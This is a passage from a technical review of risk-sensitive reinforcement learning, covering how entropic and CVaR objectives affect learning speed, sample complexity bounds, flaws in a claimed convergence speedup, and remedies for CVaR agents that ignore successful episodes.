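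where t is the number of updates times the step size. For the neutral agent the fraction equals 1. Integrating the equation gives the time each agent needs, starting from a success rate of 1%.

| β | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 50% to 99% | Total | Gradient at 1% | Gradient at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 418 | 449 | 0.086 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 108 | 108 | 216 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| −4 | 418 | 30 | 449 | 0.0025 | 0.086 |

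All three agents approach p = 1. The bold agent learns quickly at first and slowly later, while the cautious agent does the opposite. At time 108, when the neutral agent has reached 50%, the bold agent succeeds in 94% of episodes and the cautious one in 1.4%. Results from an experiment stopped at that point would wrongly suggest that the cautious agent cannot learn the task. The neutral agent overtakes the bold one at about time 139, when both succeed in 96% of episodes. The cautious agent overtakes the neutral one at about time 473, when both succeed in 99.7% of episodes.

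This order follows from the fraction in the equation, which multiplies the neutral agent's speed. As p rises from near 0 to near 1, the fraction falls from 13.4 to 0.25 at β = 4 and rises from 0.25 to 13.4 at β = −4. At the same success rate, the bold agent is therefore faster than a neutral one only when p is below 0.23, and the cautious agent only when p is above 0.77. Between those values, both are slower than the neutral agent. At a success rate of 50%, the bold agent's objective is already 0.83, so it has little to gain from further improvement, while the cautious agent's is 0.17, so most of its gain still lies ahead.

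Over the whole journey, both agents take about twice as long as the neutral one. The time from 1% to 99%, relative to that of a neutral agent, is

(|β|/2) · (exp(|β|) + 1)/(exp(|β|) − 1)

which exceeds 1 for every β other than zero. At β = ±1 the delay is only 8%, so a mild risk preference costs little here. The starting point can also decide the outcome of an experiment. With β = −4, an experimenter who starts from a policy that already succeeds half the time will find that caution makes learning more than three times as fast. Starting from 1% and stopping at 50%, the same experimenter will find that it makes learning nearly four times as slow.

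The last two columns of the table show that a gradient test can be badly misleading. With a threshold of 0.01, the cautious agent passes the test at the start of training, when its success rate is 1%, but fails it when its success rate is 99%. The neutral agent passes at both rates.

These figures assume an exact gradient. Small batches remove much of the speedup in the fast phases but leave the slow phases about as slow. Suppose each update uses ten episodes and the agent estimates E[exp(βR)] from the same batch. At a success rate of 1%, about 90% of batches contain no success and produce no update. In the remaining batches, successes make up at least 10% of the sample, and the bold agent's multiplier is much lower at 10% than at 1%. On average, the bold agent moves 2.0 times as far as a neutral agent trained on the same batches, compared with 8.7 times with exact gradients. The cautious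 agent still moves about a quarter as far as the neutral agent. By symmetry, the cautious agent loses most of its advantage near p = 1.

### The logarithm and the optimiser

The difference between early and late training comes entirely from the logarithm. Without it the objective is exponential utility, whose average here is (1 + p(exp(β) − 1))/β, a straight line in p. The equation for learning becomes

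dp/dt = p²(1 − p)² · (exp(β) − 1)/β

and the multiplier no longer depends on p. It is 13.4 throughout at β = 4 and 0.25 throughout at β = −4. The bold agent takes about 8 units of time for each half of the journey and the cautious agent 441. These look like enormous effects of risk preference, but with only two possible returns they amount to a different choice of step size.

Two agents with the same β and the same ranking of policies can have quite different learning curves if one agent's objective includes the logarithm and the other's omits it. When returns take more than two values, the comparison is harder to interpret because exponential weights also change the relative importance of different outcomes.

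The choice of optimiser can remove even the effect of the logarithm. To get from 1% to 50%, θ has to rise by 4.6, whatever β is. An optimiser that divided each gradient by its length would move θ by the same amount at every update. With steps of 0.01, all three agents would need about 460 updates to get from 1% to 50%, and about 460 more to reach 99%. Adam comes close to this when the gradient changes slowly, so in this example a difference in speed under plain gradient ascent would largely disappear under Adam.

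### Rates in convergence proofs

Proofs of convergence usually give a rate, which can hide the differences in the table. Close to p = 1, the failure rate in the example shrinks in proportion to 1/t for every β, so all three agents have the same convergence rate. But the constants differ greatly, so raising p from 99% to 99.9% takes 77 units of time at β = −4, 905 at β = 0 and 3,677 at β = 4.

*Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence to the best policy, a stronger result than reaching a policy where the gradient is small. The distance from the best value shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of iterations, or exponentially if the utility is strongly concave. The proof is for an agent that adjusts its action probabilities directly, rather than through a logistic function or a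 neural network.

The theorem requires utility to be concave in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. A risk-averse agent's utility is concave in the return but may not be concave in these frequencies, so the theorem does not prove that risk-averse agents learn faster. In the one-parameter example, the relevant frequency is p, and the entropic objective is concave in p for the bold agent and convex for the cautious one, so the theorem applies only to the bold agent. In longer episodes it generally applies to neither, because exponential utility depends on whether losses occurred in the same episode, which cannot be determined from visit frequencies.

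Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that cautious agents also converge to the best policy for a family of nested risk measures, and they bound the number of updates. For the nested entropic objective, Jonnalagadda and colleagues analyse policy iteration, which computes the exact value of the current policy and then switches to the action with the highest value in each state. They prove that no round lowers the value of any state and that the procedure converges for every β. Their theorem does not compare the number of rounds that cautious and bold agents need.

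### A claim that risk aversion speeds up training

Liu, Noorani and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient*, address the question of speed directly. They compare the ordinary and exponential versions of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that updates from complete episodes, and conclude that the exponential version can need fewer updates. The argument rests on an upper bound for the number of updates needed to bring the gradient below ε:

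(12δ₀L/ε²) · max{B, 12δ₀A/ε², 2C/ε²}

Here δ₀ is the gap between the starting value of the objective and its best value. The *smoothness constant* L limits how quickly the gradient can change with the parameters. A, B and C describe the size of the sampled gradients. If the gradient is exact, A and C are zero and the bound grows as 1/ε², which is the rate in the paper's abstract. With noisy gradients, the bound grows as 1/ε⁴.

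Liu and colleagues then derive a smoothness constant of L for the risk-neutral agent and αL for the risk-sensitive one, where α is a ratio they assume to be below 1. A smaller constant gives a smaller bound, which they interpret as faster convergence.

This would be weak evidence even if α were below 1. A lower upper bound doesn't mean fewer updates, as Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge. The comparison also holds δ₀, A, B and C fixed, although all of them can change with the objective. It uses the same threshold ε for both agents, which is unfair for the reason described earlier. For example, halving the neutral objective halves both δ₀ and L, so with ε fixed, the bound for exact gradients falls to a quarter. Comparing bounds would then suggest that the agent learns four times as fast, although only the units of reward have changed.

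The original paper makes essentially this mistake. Its objective is the average of β · exp(βR), where exponential utility has exp(βR)/β. The two rank policies identically, but the first is smaller by a factor of β², which is 0.01 at β = −0.1. Write x for the sum of the absolute discounted rewards in an episode. The paper's condition for α < 1 is

|β| · exp(|β|x) < x

At β = −0.1 and x = 1, the left side is 0.11 and the condition holds comfortably. This is because the objective has shrunk, and a risk-neutral agent whose rewards were divided by 100 would show a similar improvement. The condition fails for any episode without reward, where x = 0 and the left side is |β|.

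A later revision of the paper switches to the usual exp(βR)/β. This removes the artificial shrinkage, and the theorem no longer works. With u = |β|x, the condition becomes

exp(u) < u

which no number satisfies, because exp(u) is always at least 1 + u. The ratio α is now exp(u)/u. Its smallest possible value is e, about 2.72, at u = 1, but the revised paper still gives the minimum as β²e, which was correct for the old objective. The version of August 2025 contains both errors. Once they are corrected, the same argument gives the risk-sensitive agent a smoothness bound at least 2.7 times as large as the neutral agent's. That isn't evidence that risk-sensitive training is slower, because both figures are upper limits, but the claimed theoretical advantage is gone.

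### The missing factor for past rewards

The paper's gradient also wrongly drops the factor for rewards already received, as Noorani and colleagues did, and weights each action only by the exponential of the rewards still to come. The paper then calculates the smoothness constant by rearranging the exponential of a sum as if it were a sum, which is valid only for plain returns.

Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, study tasks that never end and divide them into cycles, each running from one visit to a chosen state to the next. They multiply each action's gradient by the exponential of the entire cycle's cost, including costs incurred before the action. The resulting noise can have infinite variance, so they cap the exponential and raise the cap gradually during training. Their proof concerns convergence to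 a stationary point, not whether risk aversion speeds up learning.

The effect of omitting past rewards depends on the task. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds that Liu and colleagues used, the agent is rewarded only on reaching the goal, so there are no past rewards to omit and the gradient is correct. In Cart-Pole, the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step, so the past reward depends only on the step number. Omitting it leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the relative weight of early and late actions. With β = −0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the action at step 100 gets about 570 times too much weight relative to the first action. Any resulting speedup in learning would come from this extra weight on late actions and would have little to do with caution.

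### What happened in the experiments

The original experiment used a 6 × 6 MiniGrid room in which the agent starts at a random position and must reach a goal square. Each update used ten episodes of up to 200 steps, and training lasted 800 updates. Liu and colleagues ran each setting with three random seeds. They judged that the neutral agent's learning curve stabilised after about 7,300 of its 8,000 episodes. The agent with β = −0.1 took about 4,000 episodes, and those with β = −0.2 and −0.5 took about 3,000. At β = −10, learning broke down. They reported that the difference in how fast the reward rose was not significant, and that the main benefit was a steadier curve with fewer extreme values.

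They also report that the gradient shrank faster for the mildly cautious agents and became too large at β = −10. The scale of the objective could explain most of this. If each episode returns 0 or 1, the average gradient at any given policy is a fixed multiple of the neutral agent's.

| β | Original objective, β · exp(βR) | Revised objective, exp(βR)/β |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
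| −10 | 10 | 0.10 |

Even if the agents learn in exactly the same way, the original objective predicts the reported pattern of small gradients at β = −0.1 and −0.5 and a large gradient at β = −10. The revised objective instead predicts the smallest gradient at β = −10. But on the project page for the revised paper, Liu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) still describe the gradient at β = −10 as large, so the published curves probably come from the original objective.

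The scale of the gradient should have had little effect on the policies, because the agents used Adam, which largely cancels it. Using Adam also makes the experiment hard to connect with the theory, which describes plain gradient steps.

The paper does not mention a baseline, and the lack of one may explain more of the difference in steadiness. Without a baseline, the neutral agent in MiniGrid gives failed episodes a weight of zero and learns only from successes. At β = −0.1, the exponential weights are −10 for a failure and −9.05 for a success, or a hundredth of that under the original objective. These weights act like a high baseline, which could well have kept the agent from settling too early, as in Chung and colleagues' experiments. At β = −10, a success has almost no weight, so the agent learns only from failures. Once failures are rare, most episodes contribute very little to the update,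 and Adam may turn an occasional failure into an unusually large step. That would produce an oscillating curve like the one in the paper even if the agent were not excessively cautious.

The revised paper adds Cart-Pole and a navigation task, with ten runs per setting. On Cart-Pole, the agent with β = −0.1 learned faster than the neutral agent and reached higher returns. Both agents have the same best policy for this task, so the difference is in learning. Risk aversion is an unlikely cause, though, because a risk-seeking agent also learned faster in the experiment by Noorani and colleagues.

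In the navigation task, a robot that can move in any direction has to get past an obstacle to a goal. The neutral agent's returns oscillated widely. Agents with β = −0.5 and −1 were steadier, improved faster and reached higher average returns. At β = −5 learning was slow, which Liu, Gupta and colleagues attribute to a policy that avoided the obstacle so strongly that it made little progress. The best policy for a cautious agent may differ from the neutral agent's, since a wider path around the obstacle gives up some reward for safety. But that difference can't explain the higher average returns of the mildly cautious agents, because the neutral agent's best policy is by definition the one with the highest average return. The neutral agent had not found that policy, so something about the exponential weights helped the mildly cautious agents train.

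Running the neutral agent with a baseline and tuning the learning rate separately for each agent would test whether caution caused the improvement. Adding bold agents with β = 0.5 and 1 would also test this. If they too overtook the neutral agent, as they did on Cart-Pole, the improvement would have to come from a property that both signs of β share, such as the uneven weighting of actions within an episode.

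## How much data risk-sensitive learning needs

Learning speed depends on how much computation an agent needs to turn knowledge of the environment into a policy, and how much experience it needs to gain that knowledge. For the nested entropic objective, the risk parameter β hardly affects the computation but can increase the experience needed by a very large factor. The theorems that establish this mostly concern small problems with a separate table entry for each state and action, and rewards between 0 and 1.

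### Computing with a known model

An agent that knows the transition probabilities can start from any values and apply the nested value equation repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, whatever β is.

To see why, suppose the estimated value of every next state is within d of the truth. A certainty equivalent never falls when outcomes improve, and adding d to every outcome raises it by d. The certainty equivalent of the next state's value is therefore also within d of the truth, and discounting reduces the error to at most γd.

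Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, show that if the agent starts from values of zero, the number of rounds it needs to bring every value within ε of the truth is at most

log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / log(1/γ)

which doesn't contain β. At γ = 0.99, where values range from 0 to 100, 459 rounds bring every error below 1 for cautious, neutral and bold agents alike.

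### A rare outcome that dominates the average

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate the average of exp(βV(s′)) from samples. Suppose an action almost always leads to a state with value 100, but about once in 22,000 tries it leads to a state with value 0. At β = −0.1, the exponential is 0.000045 for the good state and 1 for the bad one, so after weighting by probability, the two states contribute about equally to the average. The certainty equivalent is 93.1, while the ordinary average value is 99.995.

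With 1,000 samples, the agent has a 96% chance of never seeing the bad state, in which case it estimates the certainty equivalent at 100. If it sees the bad state once, it estimates 68.6. No sample of that size can give an estimate near 93.1.

Let q be the probability of the bad state and m = exp(−100|β|). For large samples, the number needed for a standard error of 1 is approximately

q(1 − q)(1 − m)² / (β²(q + (1 − q)m)²)

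The hardest case is q = m/(1 + m), where the number becomes (exp(100|β|) + exp(−100|β|) − 2)/(4β²).

| β | Samples needed if q = 2% | Hardest q | Samples needed at the hardest q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 50% | 2,500 |
| −0.01 | 541 | 27% | 2,700 |
| −0.05 | 10,900 | 0.67% | 14,600 |
| −0.1 | 4,900 | 0.0045% | 551,000 |
| −0.2 | 1,200 | 0.0000002% | 3 billion |

The last column grows roughly exponentially with |β|, but the 2% column rises and then falls. Once the bad state dominates the average, the certainty equivalent is close to log(q)/β, so a larger |β| shrinks the effect of any error in estimating q. A very cautious agent can therefore learn about a fairly common danger with little data. It needs vast amounts only when the danger barely appears in the samples but still affects the certainty equivalent.

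The figures for a bold agent mirror these. At β = 0.1, an action that almost always leads to a state with value 0 and very rarely to one with value 100 is exactly as hard to evaluate.

### Regret over many episodes

An agent's regret over K episodes is the sum of the differences between the best policy's value and the value of the policy it used in each episode. Both values here are certainty equivalents, so with H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed KH. Fei and colleagues stressed this point in 2020 because it means that an exponential factor in a regret bound does not come merely from the units in which value is measured.

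For S states, A actions and T = KH steps in total, one of their two algorithms has regret of at most about

((exp(3|β|H²) − 1)/(|β|H²)) · √(H³S²AT)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. They also proved that for large enough K and H there are problems on which every algorithm has regret of at least about

((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) · √(T log T)

Some exponential dependence on H is therefore unavoidable in the worst case. But the upper bound has H² in the exponent and the lower bound has only H, which left a very wide gap between them.

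Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed the square. Their value-iteration algorithm has regret of at most about

((exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H)) · √(H⁴S²AK)

With H = 10 and |β| = 0.1, the first factor falls from about a trillion to 1.7.

The improvement came from two changes. First, the new proof tracks errors in the exponentials of the values, while the earlier proof tracked errors in the values themselves. In the earlier proof, each step back through the episode multiplied the error by exp(|β|H) in the worst case, which over H steps produced the H² in the exponent. In the new proof, for a bold agent, each step multiplies the error only by exp(βr), where r is that step's reward and is at most 1. Second, the new exploration bonus shrinks as the episode proceeds, because little reward remains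 to be uncertain about near the end. The old bonus was as large at the end as at the beginning.

The new bound can still imply a large data requirement. At |β|H = 10, its first factor is about 2,200. The bound grows with the square root of K, while the regret of an agent that learns nothing can grow in proportion to K. It therefore takes about 2,200², or nearly five million, times as many episodes as in the risk-neutral case for the bound to fall below KH.

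### Samples from a simulator

*Sample complexity* is the number of samples an algorithm needs to get within ε of the best possible result with probability at least 1 − δ. In *value learning* the result is a set of accurate values, and in *policy learning* it is a policy whose value is nearly the best. Mortensen and Talebi assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action, so the agent doesn't have to explore. Their method samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and applies the value equation to the estimated model.

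They prove that, for small ε, no algorithm can solve every problem with fewer samples than about

S · A · exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²β²)

The proof uses problems much like the example above. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever or to a state that gives no reward. Two versions of the problem differ slightly in the probability of reaching the rewarding state, and their correct values are more than 2ε apart. An algorithm that cannot yet distinguish the two versions must give a wrong answer for at least one of them.

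Mortensen and Talebi could only show that their own method needed no more than a number of samples growing as exp(2|β|/(1 − γ)). In October 2026, Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the factor of 2 from the exponent. For value learning and small ε, the upper bound is now about

S · A · exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²)

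The algorithm is the same, but the new proof gives a tighter bound. The old proof combined the largest possible spread of the exponentials with their smallest possible average, but the two can't occur together. When the average is near its minimum, almost every sample is too, so the variance must be small. The new proof accounts for this, and its worst case is the hardest q in the table.

At γ = 0.99, raising |β| from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) by about 148, but the whole expression grows by a factor of only about 37 because it has β² in the denominator. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is now polynomial in 1/(1 − γ), but at γ = 0.99 it is still a factor of about 10,000 for value learning and can be larger for policy learning. The bounds are therefore much more informative about how the need for data grows with |β| than about how many samples a given agent needs.

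Both bounds hold for either sign of β, so in the worst case a bold agent needs as much data as a cautious one. The upper-bound proof handles the two signs almost identically, because multiplying all the exponentials by a constant makes the bold agent's estimation problem look like the cautious agent's. On a particular problem, the two agents can need very different amounts of data, as with the skewed returns discussed earlier.

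### Where the worst case says little

The lower bound is uninformative when |β| is very small. Its exact form has exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) − 3 in place of the exponential, which is zero or negative when |β| is at most (1 − γ) · log 3, or about 0.011 at γ = 0.99. The upper bound still applies there. At |β| = 0.01, its leading term is only 9% above its limit as β goes to zero, although that limit is about 100 times the best known bound for risk-neutral learning. These bounds give no reason to expect the actor-critic agents with β = −0.001 in the Cart-Pole experiments of Noorani and colleagues to need noticeably more data than risk-neutral ones.

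If rewards span a range of w instead of 1, the exponent becomes w|β|/(1 − γ), which is |β| times the largest possible difference between two discounted returns. (Mortensen and Talebi's remark on this first divides β by w, but their derivation shows that it should be multiplied.)

Most problems need less data than the worst case. For example, if the environment is deterministic and the agent knows this, one sample of each state-action pair reveals the whole model, whatever β is. Mortensen and Talebi tested their method on RiverSwim, a row of eight states with a small, easily reached reward at one end and a large reward at the other. With γ = 0.95, they compared β = 0, −1 and −1.25 over 1,000 runs. More cautious agents needed more samples to reach a given accuracy, and even the step from −1 to −1.25 greatly increased the number needed.

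The experiment used at most 100 samples per state-action pair, while exp(|β|/(1 − γ)) is about 485 million at β = −1. RiverSwim is far from the worst case. The comparison between agents is also imperfect, because each curve measures the loss on that agent's own objective instead of the average return.

These theorems don't cover neural networks. The factor S · A comes from estimating each state-action pair separately. A network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, which may save a great deal of data, but it can also spread the effect of one extreme sample to states where it doesn't apply.

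### Learning from whole episodes

Real agents usually can't jump to any state they like. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, study agents that learn from complete episodes of fixed length H, without discounting. They prove that some problems require at least about

S · A · H · exp(|β|G) / (ε²β²)

episodes for small ε, where G is the largest return possible in one episode. They also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors and, for bold agents, a factor that doesn't grow with H.

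The hard problems in the proof also require exploration. The agent has to choose when to leave a waiting state, which path to follow through a tree of states, and what to do at the end. Only one combination of these choices improves its chance of reaching a rewarding state, and only slightly. The proof makes success exponentially rare for a risk-seeking agent and failure exponentially rare for a risk-averse one.

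Using G instead of H matters when rewards are sparse. If an episode has 200 steps but the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, then H = 200 and G = 1. At |β| = 0.1, exp(|β|G) is 1.11, while exp(|β|H) is about 485 million. The MiniGrid task in the previous section has roughly this structure, so its length alone is no reason to expect mild caution to require much more data. If a task gives a reward of 1 at every step, G = H and using G makes no difference.

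Unlike Mortensen and Talebi's lower bound, this one remains informative as β goes to zero. Its full form then approaches S · A · H³/ε², the standard result for risk-neutral learning.

### Other measures of risk

The exponential growth is a property of the entropic objective and not of caution in general. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, study a family of nested, risk-averse objectives that includes the entropic one, CVaR and a mean-variance measure. An *optimized certainty equivalent* of a random outcome X is

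the largest value, over all numbers η, of η + E[u(X − η)]

where u is a concave utility function. One can think of η as a sure amount that the agent takes at once, with u applied to whatever remains.

The general upper bound grows with the square of u(−1/(1 − γ)), the penalty for the largest possible shortfall. At γ = 0.99, this shortfall is 100.

| Objective | u(−100) | General data bound relative to neutral |
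|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −100 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −2,000 | 400 |
| Mean-variance | −5,100 | 2,600 |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | −220,000 | 4.9 million |

These ratios leave out logarithmic factors and compare upper bounds rather than actual data requirements. The general theorem is looser than proofs tailored to one objective. For the entropic objective, the leading term of the sharper bound by Bahrami and colleagues is only 220 times its value in the risk-neutral limit. Still, as 1/(1 − γ) increases, the data requirement for CVaR grows polynomially, while the worst-case requirement for the entropic objective grows exponentially. CVaR also needs much more data when the agent focuses on a very small fraction α of outcomes, because the lower bound grows as 1/α².

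No finite number of samples can guarantee that an agent ranking actions by their worst possible outcome will find a good policy on every problem. Such an agent should avoid a disaster that has a one-in-a-trillion probability, however much reward it gives up, but ignore one that has probability zero. However many samples the agent takes, a disaster can be rare enough that it almost certainly won't appear in them. The entropic objective approaches this worst-case ranking as β goes to minus infinity, which helps explain why the amount of data it needs has no upper limit.

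### Rates for Q-learning

The algorithms so far estimate averages over stored data or keep separate values for each step of an episode. The two Q-learning algorithms of Thoppe and colleagues instead update a single table of values from one transition at a time. They work only for cautious agents. The original paper shows that the error of the two-speed version after n independent samples shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to 1/√n. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate of 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, for both algorithms when the samples come from a single continuous run under a fixed policy.

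At this rate, four times as much data halves the error whatever β is, but β affects the constants. The factor γ applies to errors in the values themselves, so the proof for the algorithm that learns exponentials of values uses a weaker factor, which applies to relative errors in the exponentials. At γ = 0.99 and β = −0.1, with rewards of at most 1, this factor is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ below 1 for the worst starting estimates the proof allows, compared with 0.01 for γ. Close to the solution, the factor is nearly γ, so most of the run may go much faster than the constants suggest.

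Naskar and colleagues also tested the algorithms in a grid world with a cliff, where the penalty was 1 for each step and 30 for a fall. The agent slipped 2% of the time in the row beside the cliff, 80% of the time in the middle row and never in the top row. After 500 episodes, the one-speed algorithm at β = −0.0001 behaved much like ordinary Q-learning, which stayed near the cliff. At β = −10, both algorithms tended to learn routes farther from the cliff, though the two-speed version varied more between its ten runs.

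With γ = 0.9, the constants in the theorem involve exponentials of about 3,300 at β = −10, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for 500 episodes. The agents probably succeeded anyway because slips were common enough to appear often in their data, as in the 2% column of the first table. If slips had happened once in a million steps, a cautious agent would most likely have finished training without seeing one, and would have walked beside the cliff like the neutral agent.

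## Why cautious agents can stop learning

Some cautious agents learn nothing from their successes because the learning rule gives successful episodes no weight. Researchers have mostly studied this with CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. An agent trained to maximize CVaR can stop learning while its policy is still far from optimal, even when judged by CVaR.

### The CVaR gradient

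Let q be the *α-quantile* of the return, the level that a fraction α of episodes fall at or below. CVaR is then the largest value, over all numbers y, of

y − E[max(y − R, 0)]/α

and the maximum is at y = q. Because q is a maximum, a small change in it has no first-order effect, so the derivation can hold q fixed while the policy changes. The same steps as for exponential utility then give

(1/α) · E[1(R ≤ q) · (R − q) · Σ ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)]

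where 1(R ≤ q) is 1 for episodes in the worst fraction α and 0 for the rest. With a batch of N episodes, the agent sorts the returns, takes the αN-th lowest as its estimate of q, and gives every episode above it a weight of zero.

Suppose α is 0.3 and the three lowest returns in a batch of ten are −40, −35 and −32. The estimated quantile is −32, so the three episodes get weights of −8, −3 and 0, which are then divided by αN = 3. The other seven get 0, whether they returned −30 or 1,000. No weight is ever positive, so the agent learns only by making the actions in its worst episodes less likely. Other actions gain the probability that those actions lose.

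If the three lowest returns are all −32, every weight in the batch is zero and the policy doesn't change.

### Blindness to success

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". Let β′ be the share of episodes that tie for the lowest return (β′ has nothing to do with the risk parameter β). If β′ is greater than α, the worst fraction α normally consists entirely of tied episodes, so the gradient is zero. The policy then stays the same, and the next batch comes from the same distribution. They prove that the chance of escaping this state within n updates is at most

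n · exp(−2N(β′ − α)²)

With α = 0.05 and batches of 400, the gradient can be non-zero only if fewer than 20 episodes tie. When β′ = 0.25, the expected number of tied episodes is 100. The chance of escape over a million updates is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

A much smaller tie can also stall an agent. With β′ = 0.10, the bound is too loose to be useful. But the exact binomial probability of a non-zero gradient is about one in 10,000 per update, so an agent trained for a few hundred updates would probably never get one.

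Larger batches make the agent less likely to escape the zero gradient. With α = 0.1 and β′ = 0.25, about one batch in 41 gives a non-zero gradient if N = 20, and practically none does if N = 400. The batches that do have few ties, so the estimated quantile is above the tied return and the update makes the failing actions less likely.

Episodes often have exactly the same return when rewards are discrete, for example when every failed episode runs to the same time limit. Standard convergence proofs for CVaR policy gradients assume continuous returns, which rules out such ties.

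Ignoring successful episodes can also harm learning when there aren't many episodes tied at the same low return. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) tested a game in which the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. The agent was trained with a CVaR policy gradient at α = 0.2, which maximizes the average return of the worst 20% of episodes. It converged to betting almost nothing, for a CVaR close to zero, although betting an eighth of its tokens each time would give a CVaR of about 1.2. When an agent bets only occasionally, its lost bets fall in the worst 20% of episodes and make it less likely to bet again, while its won bets fall outside that group and don't affect training.

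### The Guarded Maze

Greenberg and colleagues designed the Guarded Maze to show the problem. The agent gets 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step for up to 32 steps. The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty, exponentially distributed with a mean of 32 points. Crossing the zone therefore loses the agent an average of 6.4 points, less than it would lose from the extra steps on the long path, so the short path has the higher average return.

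At α = 0.05, the long path is better because the worst 5% of episodes on the short path are the worst quarter of those with a guard, with an average fine of about 76. Greenberg and colleagues trained each agent for 250 updates, using 400 episodes per update.

| Agent | Average return | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, their method | 2 | −7 |

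The CVaR agent avoided the guard but never reached the goal. Its CVaR was better than the neutral agent's, so an experimenter who compared only these two agents could mistake its behaviour for successful caution. The long path has a far better CVaR of −7.

At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the goal by the short path and 10% by the long one. If the short path takes about six steps, a fine above roughly 42 brings the return below −32, the return for wandering without meeting the guard. Fines that large occur in about 15 of 400 episodes, so the gradient is not yet zero, and the agent correctly learns from it to avoid the guard. As those episodes disappear, only wandering episodes remain in the worst 5%.

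By about the tenth update, every episode in the worst 5% of most batches had a return of −32. The share of episodes on the long path rose to as much as 50% around the fifteenth update, but none of these episodes was passed to the optimiser. Later, up to 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard. Greenberg and colleagues attribute most of the change after the tenth update to the momentum of the Adam optimiser, which keeps changing the policy for a while after the gradient has vanished.

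Value learners can have the same problem as policy gradients. One that estimated the whole distribution of returns and trained with CVaR also scored −32 on both measures.

### Remedies

Five remedies keep successful episodes in the calculation, and each changes a different part of it.

| Remedy | What it changes | Does it preserve the CVaR objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Start neutral, add caution later | The fraction α during training | Yes, once the schedule ends |
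| Sample hard conditions | The mix of training episodes | Yes, if exact weights correct for the sampling |
| Mix in a neutral policy | The form of the policy | Yes |
| Cap returns | The returns of good episodes | Only with the right cap |
| Add quantile gradients | The estimate of the gradient | Yes |

CeSoR combines the first two. Its schedule starts with α = 1, so that all episodes count, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. In the Guarded Maze, this schedule alone produced an agent that took the short path. Based on the average returns in the table, the long path should become better once α falls below about 0.76, after roughly 50 of the 250 updates. By the time α was low enough to favor the long path, the agent no longer sampled it. Starting from a fully trained neutral policy had the same drawback.

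The second part of CeSoR learns which conditions lead to bad returns and samples them more often. In the maze, it raises the probability of a guard and the size of the fine. Episodes from the original conditions make up 20% of each batch, in case the agent's weaknesses change. Perfect sampling of the worst fraction α would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its usual value (one twentieth at α = 0.05), though real samplers achieve less. The sampler alone did not fix the blindness either, because the optimiser still discarded the successful episodes.

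With both parts, the agent learned the long path. Greenberg and colleagues explain that the schedule lets the optimiser use successful episodes, while the sampler keeps the agent cautious. This explanation may be incomplete, because CeSoR also multiplies each episode's weight by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. With exact ratios, the sampler would leave the average update unchanged, so it couldn't make the agent more cautious on average. But CeSoR clips the ratios to between 0.2 and 5, so an episode with a very large fine may count several times too much, which may explain some of the caution early in training.

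Greenberg and colleagues also tested CeSoR on two tasks with α = 0.01. In the driving task, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely without colliding. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the neutral and CVaR agents, and the CVaR agent did worse than the neutral one even when measured by CVaR. In the server task, the agent allocated servers to user requests, and demand peaked suddenly about once in 72 episodes. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 44% below the neutral agent's and 17% below the CVaR agent's. The CVaR agent always kept eight servers running, while CeSoR normally used five and added more when needed.

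The main drawback of CeSoR is that it requires the experimenter to control the training conditions. That is easy in many simulations but often impossible elsewhere.

#### Mixing in a neutral policy

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, avoid the need for such control. Their policy is a weighted mixture,

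π(a | s) = w(s) · π′(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) · π_n(a | s)

where π_n is a neutral policy and π′ is adjustable. The CVaR gradient trains π′ and the weight w, which can differ from state to state. In most of their tasks, a separate algorithm trains π_n on all stored episodes, including those that the CVaR gradient discards. The neutral part leads the agent to the goal often enough to break up the tie among the worst returns. The objective is still CVaR, and w can approach 1 wherever the neutral policy is unsuitable.

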